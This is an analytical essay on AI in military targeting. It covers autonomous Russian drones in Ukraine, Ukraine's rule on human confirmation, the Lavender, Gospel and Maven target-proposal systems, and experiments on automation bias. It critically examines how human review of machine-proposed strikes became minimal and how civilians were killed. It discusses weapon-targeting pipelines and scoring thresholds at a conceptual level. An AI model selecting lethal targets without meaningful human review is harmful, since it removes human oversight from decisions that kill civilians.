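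The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weak evidence that it chose a target. A drone that compares the ground below with stored images and then dives on fixed coordinates would also need a camera and a computer, but no antenna. The recognition code distinguishes the two kinds of drone, and the public account of that code comes from Ukrainian officials, who belong to one side in the war. Times reporters photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that Nvidia, their manufacturer, confirmed what they were, but this evidence covers only the hardware, not the software.

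It is also unclear how much investigators recovered from the drone that killed the three civilians. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* describes it as surprisingly well preserved. Meduza says that it exploded and that the largely intact drones were others that had failed to detonate. Meduza also says that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article.

| Claim | What it rests on |
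|---|---|
| Nobody was steering the drones | No antennas in the wreckage and no radio signals from the group |
| This type of drone could recognise targets by category | Ukrainian specialists' reading of code from a recovered computer |
| The fatal drone had the same software | Mainly its likeness to the other drones in the attacks |
| It was heading for propane tanks | The categories in the code and the place it was flying towards |
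| It had selected a particular tank before it crashed | Inference; no published record of its flight shows this |

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting causing civilian deaths. Judging by the table, the deaths and the absence of a pilot are better documented than the final choice of target.

The accounts also differ on how much the Russian operators had chosen. Hindustan Times reports that they sent the drone to an area without designating a target, while Meduza and The Insider report that they directed it to a specific petrol station and left it to pick out something to hit there. In the second version, people decided to attack a petrol station in a city and the drone chose only the point to hit, which is fairly close to last-mile autonomy.

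The deaths may have resulted from a failure of steering, the skill-based part of the job, rather than from the drone's choice of target. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the station. A pilot with a video link might have steered better, or might have seen people near the building and turned away, but could have done neither if jamming had cut the link.

### A category in place of a judgement

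On these accounts, the task near Bakhmut was goal-based and the one in Zaporizhzhia was at least partly so, because each drone had some choice of what to attack. That does not necessarily make either task knowledge-based. A drone assigned to attack anything in an area does not need to reason about what a soldier or a truck is doing there. It follows a rule instead, attacking any object inside the area that resembles one of its target categories.

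The Harpy has long applied such a rule to radars, so the main change is in the category of target. An air-defence radar can be identified by its transmissions, and civilians seldom own one. A human shape in a picture could be an enemy soldier, a friendly one, a medic, a prisoner or a farmer. A program can therefore get much better at recognising people without getting any better at distinguishing those an army may attack.

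Somebody still has to do the knowledge-based work. In the Bakhmut test, it was done by whoever decided that the area contained only enemies. That person had to understand the situation, including where friendly troops were and whether civilians had left. They had to decide before launch, and the flight took about ten minutes, long enough for somebody walking at five kilometres an hour to cover more than 800 metres. The rule works only as long as the area stays as the planner imagined it, and the drones could not report that it had changed.

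A program can correctly identify a propane tank without establishing whether it supplies an army, whether people are sheltering beside it or whether the attack is worth the harm. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He also argues that machine-learning weapons can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. That may become the larger worry as the software grows more capable, but the evidence from Zaporizhzhia can be explained without sophisticated or surprising behaviour. Hindustan Times notes that software trained to recognise a single class of object is enough to let a drone make the final decision.

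Bode writes that when the military uses AI, people delegate "motor capabilities" to machines and also come to share cognitive functions with them. These drones perform one such function, recognition. But neither case tests Cummings's 2017 claim about judgement, because nobody has compared the drones' choices with those of pilots who saw the same pictures, for example of someone surrendering or of a friendly patrol that had wandered into the area.

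### Ukraine's rule on human confirmation

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Participants in the June press event, cited by Glavcom, said the government requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming the target, while AI can help with all the earlier stages. In 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Major Danylo Polozhukho, whose drone regiment was not involved in the Bakhmut test, said his unit always keeps an operator involved. He explained that its drones can lock onto a target, track it and steer themselves over the last metres, but do not select targets without an operator.

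The rule that a person must confirm an attack applies even to drones that intercept other drones. Kokhanovskyy now works on such systems, to intercept the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Ukraine is stricter here than navies that let the Phalanx fire at incoming missiles by itself.

According to Glavcom, Kokhanovskyy said the authorities are discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) attributes the statement to other officials at the event. Who said it matters a little, because a manufacturer would benefit from looser rules and an official would be better placed to know. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody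 had reported any deaths from those tests by late August.

In September the ministry maintained that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". This could mean that a person confirms each target, as the rule requires. It could also mean only that a person decides to launch, as the officer who sent ten quadcopters towards Bakhmut did. The two readings allow very different weapons, which is one reason the wording of any treaty on autonomous weapons matters.

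Confirming each target also has limits. If a pilot approves a target at 1,000 metres and then loses the link, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would take another 50 seconds to reach it. A vehicle's crew could climb out and surrender in that time. But the interval is short compared with the ten minutes near Bakhmut, and the pilot has at least seen what the drone will hit.

Anthony King of the University of Exeter thinks human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as more ethical. Tom's Hardware reports an academic's similar conclusion that the Bakhmut test must have shown the value of keeping people involved, apparently because nobody expanded it. That inference is weak, since Kokhanovskyy says the ministry's ban prevented wider use. Hit rates are better evidence for human control. The highest ones that CSIS reports are for drones whose pilots had already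 chosen the target, and no comparable figure exists for drones that search by themselves. A pilot can also pass over a wrecked truck and wait for a working one.

King's argument is strongest where a pilot can see the target before losing the link, as on most of the front line. It is weaker for a truck on a road 100 miles away, if jamming stops the drone from sending back a picture. In that case, the army can attack something that does not move, find another way to keep the link, or let the drone choose the target.

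## Target selection in Gaza and in the US Maven system

Software at a headquarters can propose a target hours or days before an attack, so a person has a chance to reject it, whereas nobody can check the choice of a drone that searches for its own target. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used such software in Gaza since 2021, and US forces used the Maven system in their 2026 war against Iran. Both militaries regard these systems as decision support because an officer formally decides on each strike. Critics say that officers approve so many proposals so quickly that their approval means little.

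### From surveillance data to a strike

Suppose an army wants to find the members of an armed group in a city. It collects phone records, intercepted messages, drone video and social media posts. Software links these data, connecting a phone number to a man, his chat groups and his home. A program then scores him by comparing his records with those of known members. If the score is above a threshold, he becomes a candidate for attack. An analyst reviews the case, a commander weighs the expected civilian harm, and an aircraft carries out the strike.

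| Step | Question | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | What did the phone or camera record? | Rule |
| Linking | Whose phone is this, and where does he live? | Rule, unless the phone has changed hands |
| Scoring | How closely do his records resemble those of known members? | Pattern-matching |
| Setting the threshold | How close a resemblance is enough? | Knowledge |
| Reviewing | Is he actually a combatant? | Knowledge |
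| Approving | Would the military gain justify the expected civilian deaths? | Knowledge |
| Striking | How does the bomb reach the building? | Skill |

A program can score people without modeling why their records look alike. A fighter's brother may call the same people as the fighter, and a police officer may belong to the same chat groups. Telling them apart from the fighter requires working out what each man does. Software can also estimate how many civilians are in a building, but no dataset contains the number of civilian deaths that a particular target would justify.

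### What officers reported about Lavender

The most detailed account of scoring in practice is Abraham's *Lavender*, published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that a program called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

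Lavender learned from the records of known members. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a person's score in such a machine: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months, or moving house often. During a war, these are poor signs of membership because civilians also lose their phones and flee their homes.

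Human Rights Watch (2024) found more technical detail in a lecture by an officer of the same unit. He described a tool that uses "positive unlabeled learning", which the organisation believes is Lavender or a closely related tool. The program receives data on some people labelled as members and on a much larger group with no label. Nobody has confirmed that the unlabelled people are civilians, so the program has no verified examples of people it should exclude.

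The labels may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on such examples could mark civilians even when it worked as trained.

The officers also explained why the army wanted the software. In earlier wars, the only people it had attacked in their homes were senior commanders, and analysts investigated each one at length. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands, far more than analysts could investigate in the old way. This volume was a reason to delegate the work to software, but the army's own policy had created most of it.

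About two weeks into the war, analysts manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. According to Abraham's sources, the army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, confirming only that the person was a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person seemed to have entered his family home, and the air force bombed the house.

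Checking the target's sex could catch some mistakes, because the military wings have no women. But B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his brother or another man, and the check could not catch those.

Officers also told Abraham that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. This replaced a knowledge-based task with a rule. An officer could compare the estimated civilian deaths with a fixed limit instead of judging whether killing a particular man was worth the expected harm.

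The estimate was crude. The software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had apparently left. If half had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five. This could be right on average but wrong for almost every house, because some stood empty while others held several displaced families. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that one unit estimated occupancy from the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower. That method misses children without phones and anyone whose battery is flat, so it tends to underestimate how many people are inside.

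### The Gospel and the supply of targets

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites for attack. The Post describes it as software that draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One image-recognition program searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. This is a good use of pattern-matching, because an analyst can check the photograph for the fabric. It is much harder to decide whether Hamas's use of half of one floor makes an apartment block a legitimate target.

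+972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) quotes former IDF chief of staff Aviv Kochavi on the gain in speed. He said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but in 2021 "the machine produced 100 targets in one day".

The comparison overstates the software's effect. In the 2014 war, years before the Gospel was first used in operations, Israel struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days, which is also more than 100 a day. But intelligence officers told the magazine that after three weeks at such rates the air force had run out of targets with military value. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the army struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day. According to the Post, the army used the Gospel to refill its list of prepared targets when it ran low. The software's main effect may therefore have been to remove a limit on how long intensive bombing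 could continue.

Software does not account for all of the increase in the number of targets. In the first five days, the army classed 1,329 of its 2,687 targets as "power targets", a category that includes tower blocks and public buildings, which can be found without machine learning. The magazine's sources said the army attacked such buildings mainly to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said all the attacks had legitimate military targets.

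### The army's reply

The IDF disputes much of this. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

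The IDF (2024) later published a fuller account of its procedures, in which an analyst identifies each target, an authorised officer approves the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the military advantage and civilian harm of that attack. Neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF also says the tools make analysts' work more precise and reduce errors.

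Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be true. But the February 2023 lecture that Human Rights Watch examined was about using machine learning "for finding new terrorists". Unless it concerned some other program, it contradicts the denial that the army makes such predictions. In November 2023 the army's spokesperson also said that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", which is hard to reconcile with the later description of it as an aid to research.

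The Post's reporting supports important parts of Abraham's. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, some of whom confirmed the scoring. Two said the army originally required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained colleagues attacked without corroboration, and another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target be male. But nearly all the sources are anonymous, so the two investigations may share some of them.

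Abraham's sources also disagree about timing. One said mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and later added tens of thousands of names to the tracking programs. It is therefore unclear how many strikes relied on Lavender with almost no further checking.

People outside the Israeli army cannot establish how it used these tools. Fortune (2024) could not verify Abraham's account, and Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools or what other intelligence it combined with them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that a full assessment would require access to the systems, though it suggests that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy. *Expedient or Reckless* (Elliott,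 2024) compares the press and army accounts and focuses on the vetting done after the software had gathered the data. That focus seems right, because even a plain database effectively selects targets if officers simply attack the people whose names it returns.

### 37,000 people at 20 seconds each

According to B., Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak. If officers spent 20 seconds on each, the whole list would take about 206 hours. One person working eight hours a day could finish it in 26 days. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock. If they divided the list equally, each would spend about 41 minutes on their share.

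These figures assume that everyone worked as B. did, and they leave out the time needed to locate each person, estimate civilian harm and approve the strike. The Post reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took between three minutes and five hours. At that rate, the whole list would take between 1,850 and 185,000 hours. The 37,000 people on it were candidates, and the army could not have struck each of them separately by 10 November, because it had struck only 15,000 targets of all kinds by then.

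The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an intelligence officer, quoted in Middle East Eye, who said that it was not feasible for people to review every target. A rough calculation makes this less certain. If 300 soldiers each worked eight hours a day for 35 days, they would have 84,000 hours, or more than two hours for each person on the list. They also had other targets to vet, so they would have had less time than that, but probably still far more than 20 seconds per person if commanders had been willing to wait. B. said that commanders were not willing to wait and "really shouted at us."

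The sample check found that 10 per cent of the people marked were not members, which would mean 3,700 errors in a list of 37,000. This figure does not measure how many people the army killed by mistake, because the army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, and a strike on a correctly identified man could also kill his family and neighbours.

The figure of 3,700 is reliable only if the sample represented the whole list and the analysts who checked it could recognise a member. Even then, the figure could be off by chance. If the sample contained 300 people, for example, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

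The more doubtful assumption is that the error rate stayed the same when officers changed the threshold. Suppose that 20,000 people meet a strict threshold, and 5 per cent of them, or 1,000, are civilians. Officers then lower the threshold, and the list grows to 37,000 people, of whom 10 per cent, or 3,700, are civilians. Among the 17,000 people added, 2,700 are civilians, which is an error rate of about 16 per cent, compared with the average of 10 per cent for the whole list.

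Lavender's error rate may have risen. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on its list were genuine members, Lavender had correctly identified 33,300, but +972 Magazine reports an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Members of Islamic Jihad could make up the difference, but then Lavender would have had to find nearly everyone in both groups. It seems more likely that the list was longest when the army was using a looser definition of a member than the one used for the 90 per cent figure. B. said that looser definitions brought in police officers and civil defence personnel.

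People have to set the score threshold for targeting, weighing the additional fighters a lower threshold would identify against the additional civilians it would wrongly mark as targets. The officer from Unit 8200 said in his lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." According to B., the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran out of targets, so the evidence needed to target a man depended partly on how many targets the air force wanted that day.

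### Maven, from labelling video to proposing targets

The American system, Project Maven, began with the much smaller task of labelling objects such as vehicles and people in drone footage. The Pentagon launched it in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. An analyst still had to decide what a labelled truck was doing. Google worked on the project but chose not to renew its contract after thousands of its employees protested in 2018.

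The Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir developed, grew out of that project, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources to show enemy positions. By the 2026 war it also used Anthropic's large language model, Claude. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the combined system suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's terms, Maven had moved from helping analyse information to helping choose an action.

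NDTV reports that US forces first deployed an early form of Maven against the militant group al-Shabaab in Somalia, and later used the system during a civilian rescue operation in Afghanistan in 2021 and to plan strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. NATO agreed to buy it in April 2025. The value of the Pentagon's contract has risen from $480 million to $1.3 billion through 2029, according to *Pentagon AI speeds warfare in Iran strikes, raising questions of accountability* (2026).

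The same article reports that Pentagon officials credited Maven with replacing eight separate targeting systems with one. Some of the time saved may therefore come from eliminating tasks such as copying coordinates from one program into another, rather than from delegating decisions to a machine.

Claims about staff savings vary widely. Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, said that it let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*. Rudaw relays a much larger claim by Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, that targeting a thousand sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, whereas one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. That would be a roughly 650- to 1,300-fold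 reduction in staff time.

The two men may have been describing different parts of the work, and both had a stake in the system's success. Sankar's figure is also less reassuring than he probably intended. If one person handles a thousand targets in two 40-hour weeks, each gets less than five minutes of human attention, unless others check them afterwards.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that US forces had used Maven in the Iran war to conduct strike missions against "13,000 targets in 38 days", Breaking Defense reports. That averages about 340 targets a day. Al-Monitor (2026) puts the first 24 hours at more than 1,000 and cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Stanley's figure counts the targets US forces hit and does not show how many of them Maven proposed or how many proposals people turned down.

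Reports of Maven's own output are vaguer. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* credits it with more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, which is about the number of targets that US forces hit. This doesn't show that people accepted almost every option, because many of the first day's targets probably came from plans that officers had made before the war, and reporters may have confused the two numbers. Rudaw, again at second hand, gives a processing rate of 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before Maven used language models. US forces never struck at close to that rate, so it is at most a measure of capacity.

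Many of the targets in Iran, such as air-defence batteries, were also easier to recognise as military than a man in Gaza who belonged to a chat group. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count that includes more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

Buildings can change use, though. Al-Monitor, citing media reports, says one of the first day's strikes hit a school in a building that had been part of a military complex. If the target list still described the building as military, the missing step was to check its current use, a fairly simple knowledge-based task. No public evidence shows whether Maven proposed the building as a target, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on the system's performance.

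### Whether the software only advises

The best argument for calling these systems advisers is that people made the most consequential choices in Gaza. Officers set the threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths, and they chose to bomb men at home. An army with the same policies and a handwritten list would also have killed many civilians. In Iran, too, people made the decision to fire, according to NDTV, which also quotes a US Central Command spokesman telling Bloomberg that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

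The pace of strikes alone does not disprove this. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer than that to consider each target, because many teams can work at once and may have studied their targets weeks earlier.

A larger number of proposals does, however, put pressure on review. A headquarters with 100 hours of analysts' time a day, for example, can spend ten hours on each of ten proposals. If better software raises the number to 400 and the staff stays the same, each proposal gets 15 minutes, unless commanders let some of them wait. The head of Unit 8200 wrote of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Software can speed up finding targets far more easily than approving them, so the analysts' checks become the obvious place to save time.

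A reviewer needs useful evidence as well as time. An analyst who sees a photograph of the suspicious fabric may spot a mistake in ten seconds, but an officer who hears only that a target has a male voice could listen for an hour without learning whether he is a fighter. Approval has some value if the reviewer can draw on evidence that the software did not use, or can question how it used the evidence it had.

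A second signature does not guarantee this. According to the Post, an analyst could open the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who took such a finding as independent confirmation could make the same mistake as the officers who trusted two Patriot batteries running the same software.

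Some of the officers defended minimal review. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He also said that, as a human, he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer said that verifying a junior target was not worth an intelligence officer's time. B. may be right that grief and anger make people worse judges, and a program applies the same criteria to everyone. But both men were arguing for letting the machine decide, which is hard to reconcile with the army's position that it never does.

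Reviewers can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out when it was wrong. According to Abraham's sources, the army stopped checking the results of strikes on junior targets to save time, so it often did not know whether it had killed the man it was aiming at. IEMed's (2025) overview of these systems also lists the lack of assessment after operations among the main concerns. Without such checks, the army could not tell whether the 90 per cent figure from its early sample still held a month later.

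Experiments can show how readily people defer to a machine's advice, but an army could also measure this in its own headquarters. It could count how many of the machine's proposed targets its analysts reject, and occasionally insert a target it knows to be false to see whether anyone notices. If analysts accept false targets as often as real ones, their review is ineffective. Neither the IDF nor the Pentagon appears to have published such figures.

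## Experiments on people checking a machine's advice about targets

Reports from the war rarely show whether an officer who approved a wrong target was careless, rushed or badly informed. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer, control the machine's advice and record whether people change their minds. Several such experiments measure automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking it. Some also look for the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

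### Why people defer

An officer who accepts a machine's label of "command post" without checking it saves the half-hour it would take to compare photographs and intercepted calls. Skipping the check is sensible if the machine is nearly always right and little depends on the answer. It becomes automation bias when the officer checks less than the machine's accuracy and the stakes justify.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that people naturally defer to authorities, whether human or machine, and that trust grows with continuous use until people hand over responsibility without noticing. They did not test this, but it fits the Army's growing confidence in Patriot after 1991.

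When people share a decision, each of them may check it less carefully, especially under time pressure. If a program proposes a target, an analyst reviews it, and a commander approves it, each person can assume that someone else has looked closely.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. An error of commission means acting on wrong advice, such as bombing a house because the software has wrongly linked it to a fighter. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Suppose software warns officers about protected buildings, but a clinic moved into an office block last week and the database does not include it. An officer who takes the lack of a warning as clearance to strike makes an error of omission. The experiments on targets have mostly measured errors of commission, which are easier to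 set up because the researcher only has to supply bad advice.

### Random advice about simulated strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone over 12 destinations. At each destination, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

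After participants answered, a robot said whether it agreed. It had told them it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it disagreed at random half the time. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

| | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
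|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' final decisions were less accurate than chance. Their initial judgments were usually right, so the robot's random disagreements were usually wrong. Its agreement was also random, but participants who heard it became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale. This may matter as much to a commander as the reversals, because advice that happens to match an analyst's mistake can make the analyst more confident in that mistake.

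The robot's appearance made little difference. Students reversed their answers about as often for a projected robot as for a life-sized one in the room. Online, people still reversed their answers 65.1 per cent of the time when a plain machine displayed its opinion in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have concluded that a robot which disagreed with them half the time was faulty. That would have been hard to judge from 12 trials, because a robot that was as accurate as the participants and made its mistakes independently would have disagreed with them on about 40 per cent of trials, or five times instead of six. Nobody told the participants which answers were correct, so they had no other way to detect a fault.

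The participants' mistake was to assume, before they changed their answers, that the robot was good at the task. The online participants rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Someone who thinks the robot is better at the task and is only half sure of an answer has good reason to change it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that people trust an unproven machine too readily, but weaker evidence that they ignore signs of failure. Participants could also check the robot's advice only against their own memory, whereas an analyst with a photograph can look at it again.

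### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants could work out the answer themselves from three features: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft.

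In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was correct.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

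The high end of this curve is less certain than the rest because few people had high scores. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve also shows how often people changed their answers without separating those who corrected a mistake on good advice from those who abandoned a right answer on bad advice.

Another result is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use its advice well, at least those who are weak at the task itself. Among participants who did badly while practising and later changed an answer on an AI's advice, the share of changes that were corrections rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

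### The same test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer from the picture.

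When the AI was wrong in these rounds, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets changed their answer to match it, compared with 18.2 per cent of the public. These estimates adjust for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The young members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

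The cadets' training may explain this, but the study cannot show that because the groups also differed in other ways. The academy selects its cadets, the public sample came from nine countries, and the surveys were three years apart. The public sample also got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets got 77 per cent. Some members of the public may not have understood the task or tried very hard, and adjusting statistically for practice scores may not fully remove that difference.

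Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure would be important evidence of under-trust, but it probably includes many people who rejected nothing. The paper describes counting rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about four-ninths of these came with AI advice, giving roughly 524 advised rounds for the whole group. The AI should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in about half of those, yet the percentages are calculated from a total of 516.

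The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected good advice. The public sample has the same problem. Its total is 1,592, but only about 1,560 rounds should have included AI advice of any kind. This does not affect the finding about wrong advice, which is based only on people who changed their answers. But the experiment does not show how often cadets rejected a useful correction.

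### Soldiers who distrust the machine

People also under-trust machines outside this experiment. The crew of the Vincennes acted on their own belief that the aircraft was descending, although their computer had recorded a climb. The cadets found AI more exciting than the public did, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people.

Distrust may depend on what the machine is advising about. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, found that participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality. One called the adviser "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". None said they had followed the machine blindly, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and Holbrook's participants might not have said so either.

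This suggests that people defer to a machine about what a picture shows but resist its advice about whether an attack is right, which would fit Rasmussen's levels. However, no experiment described here tested both kinds of advice on the same people. Even if the pattern holds, it gives a headquarters little reassurance, because a commander who carefully weighs the ethics of a strike may still have accepted the machine's identification of the man in the house as a fighter.

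### From information to decisions

The harm from relying on a machine may also depend on which stage of the work it performs. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses alarms to illustrate "degree of automation". A master alarm shows only that something is wrong, a more automated one identifies the problem, and a still more automated one also recommends a response. In targeting, the equivalents would be software that marks a vehicle as unusual, software that labels it a missile launcher and software that recommends striking it.

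A meta-analysis published in 2014 combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a correlation between the degree of automation and people's performance. A correlation of +1 means that performance consistently improved as automation increased, and −1 means that it consistently worsened.

The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the job themselves. More automation therefore helped in normal conditions but left people less able to cope with a failure. Six experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose an action. Their correlations were stronger, at +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown.

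The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better understanding of the situation. This is a reason to let software describe targets but leave people to decide what to do about them. But the figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, since the others did not measure performance after a breakdown. A complete breakdown also differs from a wrong recommendation, because an operator whose screen goes blank knows he has to take over, while an officer who sees a plausible but mistaken target may not know that anything has failed.

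Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection of studies reasonable, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex system. Most of the participants were students working on simulated tasks, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a military headquarters.

An experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) supports leaving weapon release to people. A computer found and identified the target, and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation. This shows that they stayed more alert, but not that they would have noticed if the computer had picked the wrong target.

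### What a lower catch rate costs

Suppose software proposes 400 targets a day and 40 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the mistakes let 20 wrong targets through each day, while reviewers who catch only a tenth let 36 through.

Now suppose that engineers halve the software's errors, and reviewers respond by trusting it more.

| Wrong proposals per day | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved |
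|---|---|---|
| 40 | Half | 20 |
| 40 | A tenth | 36 |
| 20 | Half | 10 |
| 20 | A tenth | 18 |

The better software would have reduced the approved mistakes from 20 to 10 with attentive reviewers, but with complacent ones it reduces them only to 18. A large enough improvement in the software could make up for having almost no review, but an army that wants to rely on this has to know the software's error rate in the conditions where it is using it.

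The catch rate alone can also mislead. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each of the 400 original proposals would catch half of the 40 mistakes, but would also reject 180 of the 360 correct targets. One approved target in ten would still be wrong, as before the review. A reviewer's judgement helps only if they reject wrong proposals at a higher rate than correct ones, so a headquarters needs to measure both rates.

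A second reviewer helps less if they defer to the first. If two people each independently catch half of the 40 mistakes, 10 remain, but 20 remain if the second approves whatever the first approved.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The participants in these experiments were mostly civilians, and nobody died if they were wrong, so deference could be more or less common in real targeting. Real stakes might make people more careful, but stress and exhaustion might equally make them more willing to accept the machine's advice.

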